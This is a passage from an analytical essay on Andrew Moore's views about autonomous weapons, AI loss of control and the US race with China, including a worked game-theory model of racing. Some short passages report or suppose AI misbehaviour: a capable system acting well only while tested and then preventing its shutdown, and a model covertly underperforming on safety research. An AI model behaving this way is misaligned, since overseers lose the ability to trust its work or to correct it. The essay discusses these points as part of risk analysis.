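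Opponents of a ban reply that speed is also the reason to have these weapons. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the process runs at human speed as long as a person has to make the decision, and warns that America's adversaries are automating faster. A ban that covered Aegis could leave a crew unable to defend itself against a large missile attack.

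Their best argument is that nobody could verify a ban, because an owner could remove the approval step from a drone's software after the inspectors leave. A country that kept its word would then face weapons it had given up. The history of arms control gives this fear some support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

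But the missile-defence argument works only against a total ban. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a narrower one, covering weapons that target people and weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with limits on the rest. Ships could still shoot down missiles. Countries could cheat, but a treaty can be useful if it makes companies reluctant to sell a weapon and officers reluctant to use it. Countries have largely kept to a 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons, even though it has no inspectors either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP, in an interview carried by Space War, that more than 100 countries have declared their opposition to autonomous weapons, and he saw a good chance that the UN General Assembly would call for a ban. Such a resolution would not bind the countries that voted against it.

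Others would regulate the decision instead of the weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is enough to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a clearly marked ambulance, but not to find out whether the men in a truck are soldiers or farmers. An operator who trusts the software will therefore mostly approve what it suggests.

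Michael Horowitz, the research director of the CNAS task force when Moore co-chaired it, discusses both killer robots and overreliance on AI in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Schneider says the real danger is generals who trust their dashboards too much. That danger matters more for Moore's own work than killer robots do. Moore's insistence on evidence that people can trace would help, provided that they have time to read it.

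Work's suggestion that machines might make fewer mistakes is harder to reconcile with Moore's comments on driverless cars. According to Pulse, he would not want to launch a fleet of them in a city, even if it would halve deaths there, without "formal proofs of correctness" showing that it would cause no unnecessary deaths. By that standard, a weapon that made half as many mistakes as a soldier would still be unacceptable without them. Such proofs seem hard to produce for a weapon, because the enemy will keep trying to deceive it. Moore is not known to have applied this standard to weapons, though.

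## Does he worry more about losing control of AI or about losing the lead in it?

Moore has said much more about the United States falling behind in AI than about people losing control of it. In 2016 he believed loss of control deserved careful thought but was probably decades away. No later statement repeating or revising that judgement has been found, but he was still warning about America's position in AI in 2022 and 2023.

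### The Skynet question

Both worries came up at the Senate hearing of 30 November 2016, where Moore testified with Horvitz, Brockman and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, asked how concerned people should be about AI in general. Route Fifty reported that he also asked whether anyone knew when Skynet, the computer system that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films, goes online. Cruz also brought up Elon Musk, who had compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

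The Computing Research Association, where Moore sat on the government affairs committee, reports in *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* that the panel saw no imminent threat. Moore said that AI systems were at best "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific ranges of data. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* quotes him as explaining that "they are only able to search the space we prescribe really well." A chess program, for instance, may search millions of positions, but it cannot find a way to win by breaking the rules, because its programmers gave it only the legal moves to search.

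Horvitz agreed that nothing like Skynet was possible with the technology of the day. He still wanted people to imagine the worst outcomes so that they could prevent them. He thought one question worth answering early was how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Brockman put general AI "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to begin with problems that researchers could already work on.

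All the witnesses agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers. Moore said that academics felt the same way, and that ethics and responsibility were a key part of Carnegie Mellon's AI curriculum. That June the university had hosted a workshop called "Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence", one of a series that contributed to a White House report (Spice, 2016, *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*).

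But when Moore told the senators what kept him awake at night, it was "the talent war".

His answer about idiot savants described the AI of 2016, but in his written testimony for the same hearing, Moore (2016) expected deep learning to open a way from narrow AI to general AI. He also wrote that AI systems "may always have limitations" and would therefore coexist with humans, but he did not say what the limitations were or why they would last. The two statements are compatible, since a machine could do many kinds of task without outthinking people at any of them. But a general system has to cope with situations its designers never listed, so Moore's reason for not worrying about narrow systems would not apply to it.

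### Calculators and aliens

Moore's longest known remarks on existential risk come from an interview that year with the broadcaster Charlie Rose, published as *Conversation with Andrew Moore on Artificial Intelligence*. Rose also visited Carnegie Mellon University for a *60 Minutes* report that CBS aired in October, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Featured on CBS's "60 Minutes"* (2016).

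Rose pointed out that Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Moore replied that it was "worth being extraordinarily careful". He grouped the question with genetically modified food and the chance that radio broadcasts into space might attract aliens. But for now, he said, researchers were building "really smart calculators" that solved specific problems.

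Rose then asked whether AI smarter than Moore would be a bad thing. Moore said billions of people were already smarter than him, and that this didn't make him unhappy. This is a weak answer, because smart people still need other people's cooperation and have to live under laws that others can enforce, while an AI smarter than everyone might be free of both constraints.

Rose asked whether AI that could outthink the whole human population could go out of control. Moore said that nobody knew how to build "something that frightening" and that his generation of researchers could not do it, though someone might start to look at the question 30 or 80 years later. He called superintelligence an intriguing science-fiction concept. When Rose objected that science fiction had often come true, Moore agreed and began to talk about testing.

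He dreaded a serious bug. He imagined a coding mistake making driverless cars all stop on the freeway on a leap day, which could kill tens of thousands of people. He recalled that faulty software in early computerised medical equipment had killed patients. He may have been thinking of the Therac-25, a machine that gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. He said that on many projects invention is 10% of the work and testing is 90%, and he was afraid that excited AI researchers would skimp on the testing.

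He also worried about malicious use of robots. Rose asked whether a brilliant but deranged person could program robots to terrorise people, and Moore said, "It absolutely could." He believed people were already working out how to put explosives on drones. He proposed developing robots that protect people, since giving up robotics would not stop the attackers.

Moore's demand for more testing is sensible for both bugs and loss of control, but it addresses bugs much more completely. In both cases a machine does what its builders didn't intend. Engineers can find the leap-day bug by setting a test car's clock to 29 February, and if they miss it, they can repair the software after the first disaster. But a very capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. If the system then gained enough power to prevent people from switching it off, they would not get a second chance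 to fix it.

His other interviews from those years add little. In 2015 he told Reese, in *A Powerful Look at the Future of AI*, that what kept him up at night was whether enough schoolchildren would want to enter the field. The summary of Metis Strategy's 2017 podcast episode, *Andrew Moore, Dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon*, lists "the two distinct safety concerns of AI" among the topics but doesn't name them. They could be bugs and malicious use, the two dangers he had discussed most with Rose, but that is a guess.

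Nothing found from 2023 to 2026 fills the gap. In September 2025 he joined a panel on putting AI tools to use across society, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Deploys the Future of AI* does not report what he said. In 2026 his company, Lovelace, said its aim was "making autonomous agents reliable in high-stakes environments". Its product deals with agents that get their facts wrong, not agents that resist correction.

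### Ten years later

"Idiot savants" no longer describes the best AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics. It found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain systems of polynomial equations can be run backwards. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October an AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years,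 said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

People still chose those problems, and proofs are unusually easy to check, so neither result shows that AI is escaping human control. But Moore's reassurance in 2016 depended on AI being able to search only where people directed it, and that technical limit has largely gone.

Moore's timescale is harder to judge. Nobody has yet built an AI that outthinks humanity, but he was estimating when someone might *start* to look at the question, and his range of 2046 to 2096 (30 to 80 years from 2016) was far too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI.

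Testing has also become harder. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models covertly did worse work on some safety research. Moore's leap-day bug, by contrast, does not change depending on who is looking for it or why.

### The talent war

Moore told the Senate in 2016 that the country should prepare a million high-school students to work in AI. He estimated that each graduate with expert training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits. Employers from Beijing to Pittsburgh to Paris were bidding for these graduates. Companies were also offering professors packages of $2 million to $3 million, while some of his colleagues struggled to fund their research on prosthetic hands.

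He thought the losses would compound, because professors train the next generation of experts. If a professor who would have taught 20 specialists a year leaves for industry, the country gains one employee and loses 200 graduates over a decade. When Senator John Thune asked how to win the talent war, Moore said it began in middle school, with more children learning mathematics and science. He told Rose that a country's most important natural resource in this century was its number of "math-trained brains", and that China had more mathematicians.

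The shortage also matters for safety, because a regulator that can't hire anyone who understands an AI system has to rely on the manufacturer's explanation of how it works.

### Rules that keep inventions at home

In his written testimony, Moore warned that without progress on regulation, AI would stagnate in the United States or American inventions would "take root abroad". He wanted new rules, and proposed that governments try them out in regulatory experiments and use their own purchasing to help good products reach the market.

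He took a stricter position with Rose, saying it was unethical to release driverless-car software onto the roads before the government had set safety standards. He also wanted Congress, not engineers, to decide whether a car should protect its driver or the person it is about to hit, though he admitted, "I know it sounds impossible."

By June 2017 he was criticising car companies, Tesla in particular. In Silicon Republic's *Robot whisperers can save manufacturing in the West, says ex-Google VP* (2017), he said that at Google he used to release something exciting, gather data and improve it. He called it "irresponsible" to do the same with safety-critical systems. He said a single disaster might turn the public against AI and delay its benefits by a decade. He was also "embarrassed and worried" that nobody had offered a real solution to AI's ethical problems.

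Moore did not think that a country had to choose between safety and the lead. With clear standards, companies would know what they could sell, and careful testing would prevent an accident that ruined the market for everyone. This reasoning works well for cars, because crashes are visible and the manufacturer gets the blame, but less well for a danger that shows up only after the most careless company has won.

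### "We are ahead. We are losing ground."

Moore told Silicon Republic in 2017 that the United States was "way behind China and Russia" in cybersecurity, where it had far fewer people. He was more positive about AI as a whole. When Senator Manchin asked at the 2022 hearing where the country ranked, Moore answered, "We are ahead. We are losing ground." He worried most about organisations, which have to change how they work before they can use automation on a huge scale.

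The other witnesses broadly agreed, although none offered a measurement. Lohn said China was gaining but the United States still led in innovation. Horvitz thought the United States led in the core science, but said technical advances now spread around the world "like lightning".

Senator Mike Rounds then asked Moore to grade the Pentagon's use of AI. Moore didn't give a grade, but he praised the people in the military who were willing to try new things and said he would be "really, really worried" if he saw only talk. He asked the senators to support Craig Martell, formerly of the ride-hailing company Lyft, who had just become the Pentagon's chief for data and AI. Martell admitted that he did not yet know "what levers to pull", according to Breaking Defense's *Google exec pushes lawmakers to support Pentagon’s AI efforts*, so Moore had some reason to fear that Martell would need help.

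In 2023 Moore told Fox News that the United States was in a race to build more *responsible* AI than its adversaries. He said some countries were getting "scarily good" at using AI for illegal surveillance, and that America had to be ready to counter it.

### Is leading a safety measure?

Moore has not laid out his reasoning formally, but his remarks over the years fit together as an argument:

1. Other countries and criminals will develop and use AI whatever the United States does.
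2. The country that leads in AI has the most influence over how the world uses it.
3. The United States would build and use AI more responsibly than its rivals.
4. So an American lead makes the world safer, and giving it up would make the world more dangerous.

He supported the first premise in 2016, when he told the senators that AI was "available to the bad guys too" and told Rose that an American refusal would just "let Europe and Asia do it". The NSCAI argued similarly, in a passage Rounds read aloud at a 2022 hearing, that adversaries will use AI against America, so America must defend itself with AI. The premise is hard to dispute for hacking tools and cheap drones. It is less certain for the most powerful models, which need enormous computing power. Horvitz guessed at the same hearing that only about two places in the United States and a couple in China could train the largest ones.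 So few developers are easier to monitor and negotiate with than thousands of hackers.

In support of the second premise, Moore told Rose that he wanted America to lead so that it could build "the automated planet that respects human life and values". Lohn gave a practical example of what a leader gains. If China succeeded in its effort to supply more of the world's AI models and datasets, the Pentagon might have to choose between the most capable systems and the most trustworthy ones. But Moore also told Rose that nobody holds on to a technical idea for long, because someone else will think of it. If he is right, the leader's influence may be brief.

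The third premise depends more on American institutions than on American technology. In his 2016 testimony, Moore proudly cited Carnegie Mellon software that could describe a caller's appearance and surroundings from the voice alone. It helped the Coast Guard investigate hoax distress calls, but a secret police force could use it to identify dissidents.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the leader can also control what it builds. Critics of the race say competition makes this less likely because it leaves less time for safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this objection mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

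In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus *s*. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

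If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d* with a safety level of *s*, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d* to overtake. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

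| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Chance of avoiding disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of avoiding disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |

The model gives Moore some support, because a leader with a big advantage can be careful, while one that is losing ground has to cut corners. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so a country that tries to get ahead in ways that frighten its rival may gain nothing. The model also assumes that a team can have as much safety as it wants if it is willing to go slower. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, researchers need time to find out, and they will have less of it if both countries speed up equally, even though the gap between them stays the same.

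A very large lead may bring dangers that the model leaves out. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. They expect a state that seeks AI dominance to face sabotage from rivals who fear how it would use its power.

The usual reply is that slowing down unilaterally doesn't remove the danger. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the host says that racing China makes loss of control more likely, but that waiting for adequate safety may give technological superiority to a country America can't currently trust. This is a good argument against a unilateral halt but not for going as fast as possible, because a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to be careful.

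Much of what Moore asked for is not open to this objection. Helping the Pentagon to reorganise, or teaching more teenagers mathematics, need not bring superintelligence any closer, and some of those teenagers may end up working on safety. The objection is stronger against his broader talk in 2016 of winning a race.

A national lead also doesn't ease the race between American companies. If two of them are almost level, each has very little time to be careful, however far behind China is. Either would risk falling behind if it slowed down without knowing that the other would too. A government standard that binds both could give them that assurance. Moore wanted this kind of rule for driverless cars.
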